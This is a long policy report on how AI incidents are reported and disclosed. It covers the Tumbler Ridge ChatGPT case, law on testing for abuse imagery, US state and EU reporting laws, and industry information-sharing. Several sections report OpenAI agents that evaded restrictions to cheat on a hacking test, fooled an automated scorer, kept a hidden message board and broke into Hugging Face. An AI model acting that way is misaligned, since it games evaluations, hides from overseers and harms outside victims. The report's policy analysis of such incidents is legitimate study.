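| RCMP | Evidence about the shooter | OpenAI volunteered information after the shooting, including the second account |
| Federal ministers | An account of OpenAI's safety protocols | Meetings and a letter, with no chat contents as of late February |
| British Columbia's privacy commissioner | OpenAI's policies and practices, and the shooter's interactions with its products | OpenAI is challenging a production order in court |
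| British Columbia's government | The chat history | OpenAI refused, and the province sued |
| Survivors, families and the province, in the California lawsuits | Public release of the chat logs | A judge ordered the release with narrow redactions |

In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner first asked OpenAI for details of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. As of 25 November, the commissioner's list of publications, OIPC's *Newsroom*, had no findings from the investigation, and the RCMP does not appear to have published any findings about the flagged account.

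OpenAI was meanwhile telling the court in California that the lawsuits belonged in British Columbia. One reason, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, was that a court there could more easily compel evidence from local witnesses. The two positions are legally compatible, but together they are awkward for a company that says it wants to cooperate.

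On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that the chat logs be made public on 8 December. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports why she rejected OpenAI's arguments for secrecy. OpenAI cited the RCMP's investigation, but the RCMP had not asked the court to seal anything. The company also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing and nobody there had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. Finally, it cited the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

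Two of these arguments relied on the interests of people who either had not asked for secrecy or opposed it. The judge accepted the worry about copycats, which was better founded. She allowed redactions of some names, and of the tactical advice and weapon-making instructions that the plaintiffs themselves had asked to redact.

The logs should be useful to independent safety researchers who study how a chatbot responds to a troubled user over many months. They can look for when the chatbot stopped discouraging her and check whether the model or her phrasing had changed beforehand. But researchers cannot tell from one shooter's transcript where the referral threshold should be, because they would also need to know how many people wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

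### Where to set the threshold

The best argument for calling the police sooner is that they may know things the company doesn't. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns. OpenAI's reviewers didn't know about those visits and had to judge from her chats alone how imminent an attack was. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. That may be true, although the earlier police visits did not prevent it.

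OpenAI argued against frequent referrals, saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reporting users raises privacy concerns. Both points are fair, and a visit to someone in a mental health crisis can also turn violent. If people with violent thoughts expect a police visit, some may stop telling a chatbot about them, which would remove a chance to direct them to help, and others will learn to present everything they write as fiction.

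Suppose a company's reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that discuss gun violence, and 10 of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict threshold, the company refers 100 accounts to police, including 3 of the 10. Under a looser one, it refers 2,000, including 8 of the 10. The looser threshold identifies five more attackers but also refers 1,895 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 379 for each extra attacker. If police visits prevent half of the attacks, that is 758 for each extra attack prevented. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting, particularly if most referrals led to a phone call from a mental health worker and not a visit from armed officers. They might not accept it if 100 times as many harmless accounts met the looser threshold.

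The numbers are invented because the real ones are not public. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests to the company, but not cases in which OpenAI called the police on its own initiative. For the first half of 2026, it lists 620 requests for account details and other non-content data, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives 224, 75 and 10 for the previous six months, so requests are growing quickly. OpenAI disclosed data in only one of those 10 emergencies.

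A count of referrals would help, but it would be more useful with the number of accounts the automated system flagged, the number staff reviewed and the number of referrals the police acted on. None of these figures would identify anyone.

Outcomes are much harder to measure. If the police visit a user who then never attacks anyone, the referral may have been a false alarm or it may have prevented an attack. If the company does not refer a user, it will probably hear about the person again only if an attack makes the news, as happened here. Researchers could compare users who fell just short of the threshold for referral with users who just passed it, since the two groups should be similar apart from the police contact. They would need to link chat accounts to police records under strict controls, and they would need legal protection against demands for the data, of the kind some health researchers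 have.

The review of old cases that Solomon described would be an easier source of data. If OpenAI published how many past accounts it had flagged, and how many more it would refer under the new criteria, outsiders could see how much the threshold for referral had changed. The company has a strong reason not to publish these figures, because each user it flagged but did not report could lead to a lawsuit. Before the September complaints, Bond counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Most of the suits concerned ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University.

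Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the case showed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, also argues for enforceable duties. It described discussions about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone notifies the police, which would give the decision to people with no stake in the company's reputation. But if a duty to report penalizes companies only for staying silent, and not for needless referrals, they will refer almost everything, and the police may then miss the serious cases.

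### Why researchers cannot test for abuse imagery

An outside researcher can test for most dangerous model behaviour by asking the model to do it and seeing whether it complies, but a researcher who tests for child sexual abuse imagery this way may commit a serious crime if the model produces it. US federal law prohibits knowingly possessing such images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and has no general exception for research. In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to "make" an indecent photograph of a child or a realistic imitation of one, and generating an image on a computer counts as making it. Good intentions do not make these acts legal, and a university ethics board cannot authorise them.

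The laws have a good purpose, since each copy of a real image harms the child again and anyone caught with a collection could claim to be a researcher. But they also make it harder to find out which models can produce the material. Testers rely instead on indirect evidence. For example, if a model will produce both sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, they infer that it could combine the two. A developer can reject such an inference more easily than an actual result.

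### How the LAION-5B study stayed within the law

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studied abuse of online platforms, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Thiel examined LAION-5B, a public collection of almost six billion links to online images, with their captions, which developers had used to train image generators including versions of Stable Diffusion. The collection was too large for anyone to check by eye, and it would have been illegal for most people to view any abuse images in it.

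LAION had already scored each entry for how likely the picture was to be unsafe, so Thiel could narrow the search without opening any images. He ran the high-scoring links through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. PhotoDNA only recognises images already catalogued, so he also looked for entries whose stored numerical descriptions resembled those of the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which has legal authority to handle the material, confirmed matches where it could. The researchers reported image links to the Centre and to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports.

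Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. Many of the links no longer worked, so the other 2,218 were not necessarily mistakes. The total is less than one in a million of the collection's entries and is probably an undercount.

The study led LAION to withdraw the dataset that month and, in August 2024, to release a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups and the Stanford team. Thiel never published an image or a link, but developers and the public could rely on the finding because they needed only the method, the two totals and the name of a body they trusted to have checked it.

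This approach does not work for a newly generated image, which has no fingerprint in any database. Testing whether a model can make such an image requires trying to generate one.

### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025, the British government tabled an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that empowers ministers to authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether a model will generate child abuse images. Authorised testers can do this without breaking the law. The government had in mind organisations like the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that already finds and removes such images with official approval. Testers can also check a model's protections against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

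The exception protects nobody until ministers have designated the testers and set conditions for handling what they produce. An academic without that status can still be prosecuted. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the power but wanted testing to be compulsory, since a developer that expects bad results has little reason to invite testers.

Testers will produce illegal images that they must delete or lock away, so other researchers will never be able to repeat their work from the raw results. Those researchers could still learn a lot from each model's failure rate and a general description of how its safeguards failed. But if testers report only to the developer, legalising testing in Britain will add little to what outsiders know.

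### A million reports and few leads

Companies in the United States must report to NCMEC any apparent child abuse material they find on their services, and NCMEC passes the reports to the police. The law lets companies decide most of what a report contains. According to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*, the company's reports may include the material itself and information about the user and the child.

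NCMEC received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found child abuse images while scanning data it planned to use to train AI models. Amazon did not tell NCMEC where it had obtained the images. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called Amazon's reports "inactionable" for that reason, and said the AI-related reports from other companies contained enough detail to pass on to the police.

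Amazon replied that the data came from outside sources and that it had no details about the images' origin that would help investigators. It also said that it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced many false positives. That setting is right for cleaning training data, where wrongly deleting a harmless picture hardly matters, but it is much less suitable for generating police reports, where someone has to deal with each mistake. Amazon could have kept the web address of each file when it collected the data, so that investigators would at least have known which site to look at after a match.

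The million reports also misled people about the size of the problem. Most of them concerned existing pictures in training data, but a reader could easily think that AI systems had produced a million abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation counts only reports that its analysts have confirmed as containing AI-generated abuse material. It had 426 in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. The two bodies receive different material from different sources, so the gap does not show that either figure is wrong, but only the Foundation's figure gives any indication of what people are making with AI.

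Police and researchers needed different information from Amazon. A prosecutor needs the original file, where and when the company found it, and the account or website it came from. In the United States, a company must preserve the contents of a report for a year so that the police have time to ask for them. Researchers trying to reduce the problem need to know how many reports came from scans of training data, how many from pictures users uploaded and how many from images a model generated, with duplicates removed and false positives estimated. They do not need the prosecutor's evidence and could not lawfully receive the file.

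A company could supply both from the same form by adding a field for how the material arose. NCMEC would send the identifying details to the police and publish only totals. OpenAI's headline figures lack this information. The company sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. It may file several reports about one user or one image, and follow-up reports count towards the total. The figures alone therefore don't show how many people were involved, or how often one of OpenAI's own models made the image.

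## What reporting laws collect and who may read it

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents to a state agency, and the European Union has a similar requirement. These laws could help authorities rely less on what developers choose to reveal. But the three state laws require only a few lines of information, and none of the four laws gives independent safety researchers a right to read the reports.

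The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, was enacted first and took effect in January 2026. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The governor negotiated changes and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That version, bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original text with one much closer to California's. The third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

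All three state laws cover developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these developers must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act gives few details about the reports. The Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models gives more detail for companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

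| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after deciding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
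| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate rule |
| Required content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description | Code: harm, chain of events, model involved, company's response, root cause |
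| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt, including copies sent to other agencies | Exempt | Confidential under Article 78; general access rules allow refusal |
| Onward sharing | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies, so the FBI or state police but not city police | Any other governmental entity, including police | Same as California | Other EU and national authorities; foreign regulators under an agreement; duties under criminal law still apply |
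| Summary of incidents | Yearly from 2027, anonymised totals | Yearly from 2028, anonymised totals | Yearly from 2029, anonymised totals | None required |

The 24-hour rule would not have required OpenAI to call the police about a user like the Tumbler Ridge shooter. It applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, and telling a chatbot about a planned shooting does not count, however imminent the attack.

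### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. All three states use the same definition, so the question of whether OpenAI had to report the break-in would be the same under any of their laws. Arnold and Llerena concluded that month that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

Most of the definition requires physical harm or enormous damage. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

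An incident without such harm qualifies only if a model deceives its developer, and the deception has to meet three conditions at once.

**Deception that subverts controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might meet this condition, since they had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to cheat on its test. But the agents might also have been using any means to finish a task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The argument that they met the condition became stronger in August, when METR reported that their main aim was to learn how to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI could still argue that an automated scorer is not one of its "controls", and that the agents were not hiding from the people supervising them.

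The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is probably the easiest condition to meet. The agents were taking a hacking test, but OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited financial damage is far from mass injury. Better hacking ability makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. California could reply that its definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and that both had just happened. It would still have to show a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law also sets no baseline for judging whether the risk has "increased".

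If any one of these conditions is in doubt, a company's lawyers have a reason not to file. Resolving the doubt takes an investigation, and Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require a company to have this information before it reports, because reporting is supposed to produce it. That investigation can take longer than the deadline allows. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline counted from then would have expired on 4 August. METR did not see reasonably complete transcripts until 15 August.

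California's reporting period starts when a company discovers a critical safety incident. A company could therefore argue that the period has not started because it has not yet established that the event qualifies. New York and Illinois partly close this gap by starting the period once the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company can still delay the deadline by avoiding looking for those facts.

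California might have learned very little even from a prompt report. OpenAI could have complied by writing that on 11–13 July an internal model, during a cybersecurity test, left its test environment and accessed another company's systems, and that the incident was reportable because the model had deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The public already knew more from OpenAI's statement of 21 July. OpenAI would not have had to mention the earlier warnings, the instructions given to the agents or the agents' reasoning. The law lets a company amend its report when it learns more but does not require it to.

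Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report any event likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks. This would include a failure of safeguards or an unexpected capability in hacking or biology, even without proof of deception or harm. Companies could send a short notice at first and a fuller account once they had contained the incident, and agencies would have the power to investigate. The argument for requiring reports on a broader range of events is reasonable as long as each report takes so little effort, though companies object to broad requirements even then.

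The EU definition fits the intrusion better. A break-in can cause serious harm to property, and the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include cyberattacks. It is less clear whether the Act covers the models involved. The Act applies to models on the EU market and excludes research and testing before release. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model, but the rest ran on a public one, so OpenAI would have been unwise to assume it had no duty to report in Europe.

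A report under the code would also have been much more useful. Signatories must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. This is close to what METR set out to discover, although the company would write the analysis itself. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

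### What agencies may pass on

A state agency that receives a critical safety incident report may share it with other parts of government. California and Illinois list the recipients and tell officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before sending anything. New York lets its office use its own judgment and asks it to consider sending reports to the state attorney general. None of the laws requires an agency to pass on a report, and none of the lists includes private victims. If OpenAI had reported the intrusion before Hugging Face worked out who was responsible, California would have had no duty to tell Hugging Face.

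The rules are stricter for what developers report about their own use of AI. Normally every three months, large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California and Illinois restrict these summaries to staff with a "specific need to know", and neither state's law includes them in its list of what officials may send to the federal government and others. But New York explicitly allows its office to share them.

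Suppose OpenAI had assessed this risk in June 2026 and mentioned in its summary that agents were leaving each other messages in a shared package store. That was not yet a critical safety incident under any reading. A California official who understood the danger could have asked OpenAI about it, but had no clear legal authority to alert a federal cyber agency. Arnold and Llerena, who want reports shared more widely, find such restrictions confusing. The summaries describe unreleased models, which is a reason for caution. But New York allows sharing while exempting the shared copies from public-records requests, and the other states could do the same.

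The laws protect companies against publicity much more than against prosecution. None of the three bars the state from using a report in a lawsuit or a criminal case. Illinois leaves developers most exposed to legal action. Its engrossed bill, which later became Public Act 104-0538, requires developers to send each report directly to the attorney general, the only official who can seek a fine. A developer describing its own failure would therefore be writing to its likely opponent in court, so its lawyers would probably keep the description very short.

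Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The article protects trade secrets and source code, as well as inspections, criminal proceedings and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

This confidentiality does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, and it does not override any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. European police could therefore obtain an incident report through their national procedures. Deletion makes it harder to learn from incidents than confidentiality does. If the AI Office deletes an incident file after closing the case, the company is protected from leaks, but nobody can consult the file when a similar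 failure occurs three years later. The code of practice partly compensates by requiring the developer to keep its own incident records for at least five years.

Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena see this as a chance for the United States, because the AI Office may soon hold information that would help American agencies protect the public. It would be odd for those agencies to get this information from Europe, since the companies involved are mostly American. Sharing would also require a suitable American regulator. The state offices that collect AI incident reports are not national regulators, and no federal agency administers an equivalent reporting duty.

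### What an independent researcher can obtain

A researcher who asks California, New York or Illinois for a critical safety incident report will be refused. The exemptions cover the whole report, including passages that contain no trade secrets, and they do not expire, even after the company has fixed the problem. An outsider may not even be able to confirm that a developer filed a report. Copies that reach a federal agency would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but its exemption for confidential business information would probably cover most of the content.

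The yearly summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. That works well for thousands of reports but is almost useless for a few, and very few companies train models large enough for the laws to cover. Suppose California receives three reports in a year, two about deception by internal models and one about stolen model weights. If the summary describes what happened, readers who follow the news can probably guess the companies. To prevent that, the state would have to say only that it had reviewed three incidents, at least one of which involved internal use.

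Researchers can give information to the agencies more easily than they can get information from them. All three states must set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, so a group like Transluce could submit evidence it found in public archives. Officials must review reports from developers, but they don't have to review or answer reports from the public.

New York's law has the most promising provision for researchers. It lets the office adopt rules requiring additional reporting or publication, expressly including information from after a critical safety incident. The office could require a company to give a de-identified account of the cause once it has finished investigating. The law does not oblige the office to do this, and it is unclear whether it will.

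Illinois gives independent auditors much deeper access. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year and show the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can forbid them to copy it or take notes.

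The auditor checks whether the company follows its published safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore examine how staff handled a particular warning, which OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded. But the company chooses the auditor, and the law does not require the auditor to explain why a model misbehaved. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the attorney general also receive only the redacted copy.

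Researchers in Europe have two routes, neither of them strong. Anyone who lives in the EU can request Commission documents under its general transparency rules, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and can demand access to the model for this purpose. Those experts could do the reruns that METR could not do at OpenAI, but they would be working for the regulator and bound by Article 78, so they would have no right to publish their findings.

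### How Europe gives researchers access to platform data

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act gives independent researchers a right to non-public data. Article 40 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give such data to "vetted researchers". These researchers may use it only to study certain risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and what the platforms do about those risks.

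A researcher applies to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, or to the regulator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data, can keep it secure and will publish their results free of charge.

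If the regulator in the platform's country approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for a change, it must suggest another way to provide the data or a substitute that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

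The platform therefore does not choose the researcher or the research question, and it can cite trade secrets to negotiate how the researcher sees the data but not to refuse access. METR, by contrast, had to agree the questions with OpenAI and accept the dates the company set. METR would probably have struggled more with the conditions on independence, because it would have had to disclose its free credits from OpenAI and persuade a regulator that they did not matter.

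The right does not cover the records that matter most in AI incidents. It applies to large platforms and search engines, not to AI developers as such. A chatbot's search function might be large enough to qualify, but researchers could then request only data about that service's risks, not transcripts of an unreleased model breaking out of a test. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data only since October 2025, so the system also has a short record. Platforms may resist even the weaker duty to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

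A similar right for AI incidents would probably work better for a second investigation than for the first, because vetting and objections can take months and OpenAI gave METR access much sooner than that. A vetted researcher could later have requested the records of the 19 July takeover, which OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded. The researcher might have had to read the raw reasoning on OpenAI's premises, as METR did.

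### The choices behind a reporting system

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine and rail, and identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make. The state laws and H.R. 9333, a bill before Congress, show how different the resulting systems can be.

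| Choice | Options | State laws | H.R. 9333, as its sponsor proposed to amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Warning the authorities, backed by fines | Learning |
| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders, governments | Developers and the public report to state agencies | Companies, researchers and others report to a federal programme |
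| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mostly safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Hazards, with no harm needed |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Undecided |
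| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing within government, yearly totals, possible fines | A national database, with disclosure rules still to be developed |

Wei and Heim found that one system could in theory serve both learning and accountability, but few systems do because the two goals usually call for opposite choices. Fines, for instance, can deter voluntary reports. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The state laws instead use one short form. It gives a prosecutor a date and a company's name but contains too little for a safety researcher to learn from, and the threat of a fine discourages the company from adding more.

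Who can report also matters, because each party sees a different part of an incident. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which one system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. A system that collected only OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion would have missed the victim's server logs. The state laws allow victims to report but give them no particular reason to do so.

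Some AI incidents are also difficult to classify by type. Wei and Heim separate safety incidents, in which an AI system causes harm, from security incidents, in which an outsider compromises one. The same break-in was a failure of model behaviour for OpenAI and a hostile intrusion for Hugging Face. If the two companies had reported to different agencies under different headings, officials might have taken longer to notice that both reports were about the same event.

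### The federal bills

Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9333 on 18 June 2026, and the House referred it to its science committee. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), aims to create a programme for voluntary reporting of AI flaws. Ross then offered a replacement text dated 20 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). There is no sign that the bill has become law.

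The replacement text would put the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, in charge of the programme. NIST would first bring together companies, academics, nonprofits and government agencies to agree on definitions and reporting methods. It would then build a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one. A university or research institute could run the database, which could give researchers access to the data, but the text does not specify who else could read it.

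The bill defines a flaw as a condition or behaviour that allows a system to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intends or suffers harm. This definition would cover nearly everything that goes wrong, but reporting would be voluntary. OpenAI could have used it to report its agents' secret message board in May, two months before the break-in. The state laws make reporting mandatory, but only for events so extreme that they may almost never happen.

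The replacement text gives companies little reason to take part in a voluntary system, because it does not guarantee confidentiality, limit how regulators use reports or protect companies from lawsuits. Independent researchers who find flaws in other people's models would have more reason to contribute, but they would get no safe harbour either. NIST could work out disclosure norms with the participants, but courts would not have to follow them.

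The bill would require NIST to build the infrastructure for reporting flaws, but for incidents NIST would only convene interested parties to consider a voluntary process and assess whether it would be worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years of the law's enactment. Even if Congress passed the bill soon, the United States might therefore have no federal system for collecting AI incident reports before 2030.

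A second bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9477 on 25 June. The bill could also change what the states receive, because all three state laws allow developers to follow an approved federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, but California would not, so its Office of Emergency Services could learn less about AI incidents than it does now.

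## Voluntary pools of incident data

AI companies also exchange some safety information that no law requires them to report. Six of the largest do so under a closed agreement, and outsiders cannot see what they share. The AI Incident Database is open to everyone but consists mostly of what journalists have already published. Several groups have proposed a pool that would take confidential reports from companies and outsiders and publish the lessons.

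### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. The companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year deciding what the agreement would cover and setting up legal protections.

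Members can share information about flaws in a model, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They can also share information about threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, along with indicators of compromise. The third category is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to hack, help with biological weapons, or act autonomously.

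The agreement had to address two legal concerns. Competition law can treat an exchange of information between competitors as collusion, for instance when it helps them coordinate prices or release dates. A report on how someone broke a model may also reveal how the developer built it. The Forum therefore kept the scope narrow and allowed members to use what they receive only for nine purposes related to safety or security: detecting threats, developing safer models, planning incident response, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. A member that learns how attackers got past a competitor's filter can fix its own filter, but it may not use the details to build a cheaper product. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read the report will still know the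 details when working on products.

The published list of nine permitted uses does not mention warning a victim or informing the police or a regulator. One permitted use is research that makes independent evaluations possible, but the evaluators do not get the data. Governments and independent researchers cannot join, although the Forum's founding mandate in 2023 was to set up sharing among companies, governments and other "relevant stakeholders". The Forum plans to add other frontier AI companies first and is exploring how to share with governments.

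In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum claimed that sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. Its *Progress Update*, published that February, has slightly more detail. Members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about vulnerabilities, and the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous ends. Neither document gives the number of reports shared or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also called the details of the agreement's use unclear. The Forum could publish a yearly count of reports without helping attackers, though it has good reason to keep working jailbreaks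 secret.

The press has reported one specific use of the Forum, which protects the companies' revenue as well as the public. A Bloomberg story in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, reported that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect customers who train imitation models on their models' answers. The companies argue that such copies are dangerous because they often lack safeguards. People familiar with the matter said the companies were still sharing little of this information because they were unsure what competition law allowed, a question that a year of work by lawyers had evidently not settled.

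### Whether sharing should trigger a duty to report

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. It also wants near misses and other early warning signs to be shared mainly through voluntary channels, so that agencies do not receive so many reports that they overlook the serious ones.

Under this arrangement, a company could warn its competitors about a danger without telling the government. By contrast, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. California officials said the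 Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

The Forum has a point about how companies would behave. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a company has good reason to believe a reportable incident occurred. A detailed warning to competitors would be evidence that it had, so its lawyers might tell it to wait before warning anyone. Legislators could solve this by barring officials from using the warning as evidence while keeping the duty to report the event. If they instead exempted anything a company had already shared, the company could avoid reporting to the government by telling its competitors first.

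The incident with OpenAI's agents provides some evidence of how voluntary channels handle early warnings. By late May 2026, OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board and their forbidden internet access, behaviour that seems to fit the Forum's category for hacking and autonomy. There is no public account of OpenAI warning the other members. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public admission, so it had probably not received an earlier warning that prompted it to look. A legal duty to report might have failed too, because the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the message board. But a duty backed by fines at least gives a company a reason to make sure such observations reach someone responsible.

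### What the AI Incident Database can show

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database, download it or submit a report. Sean McGregor began work on it in late 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit he helped found, now runs it.

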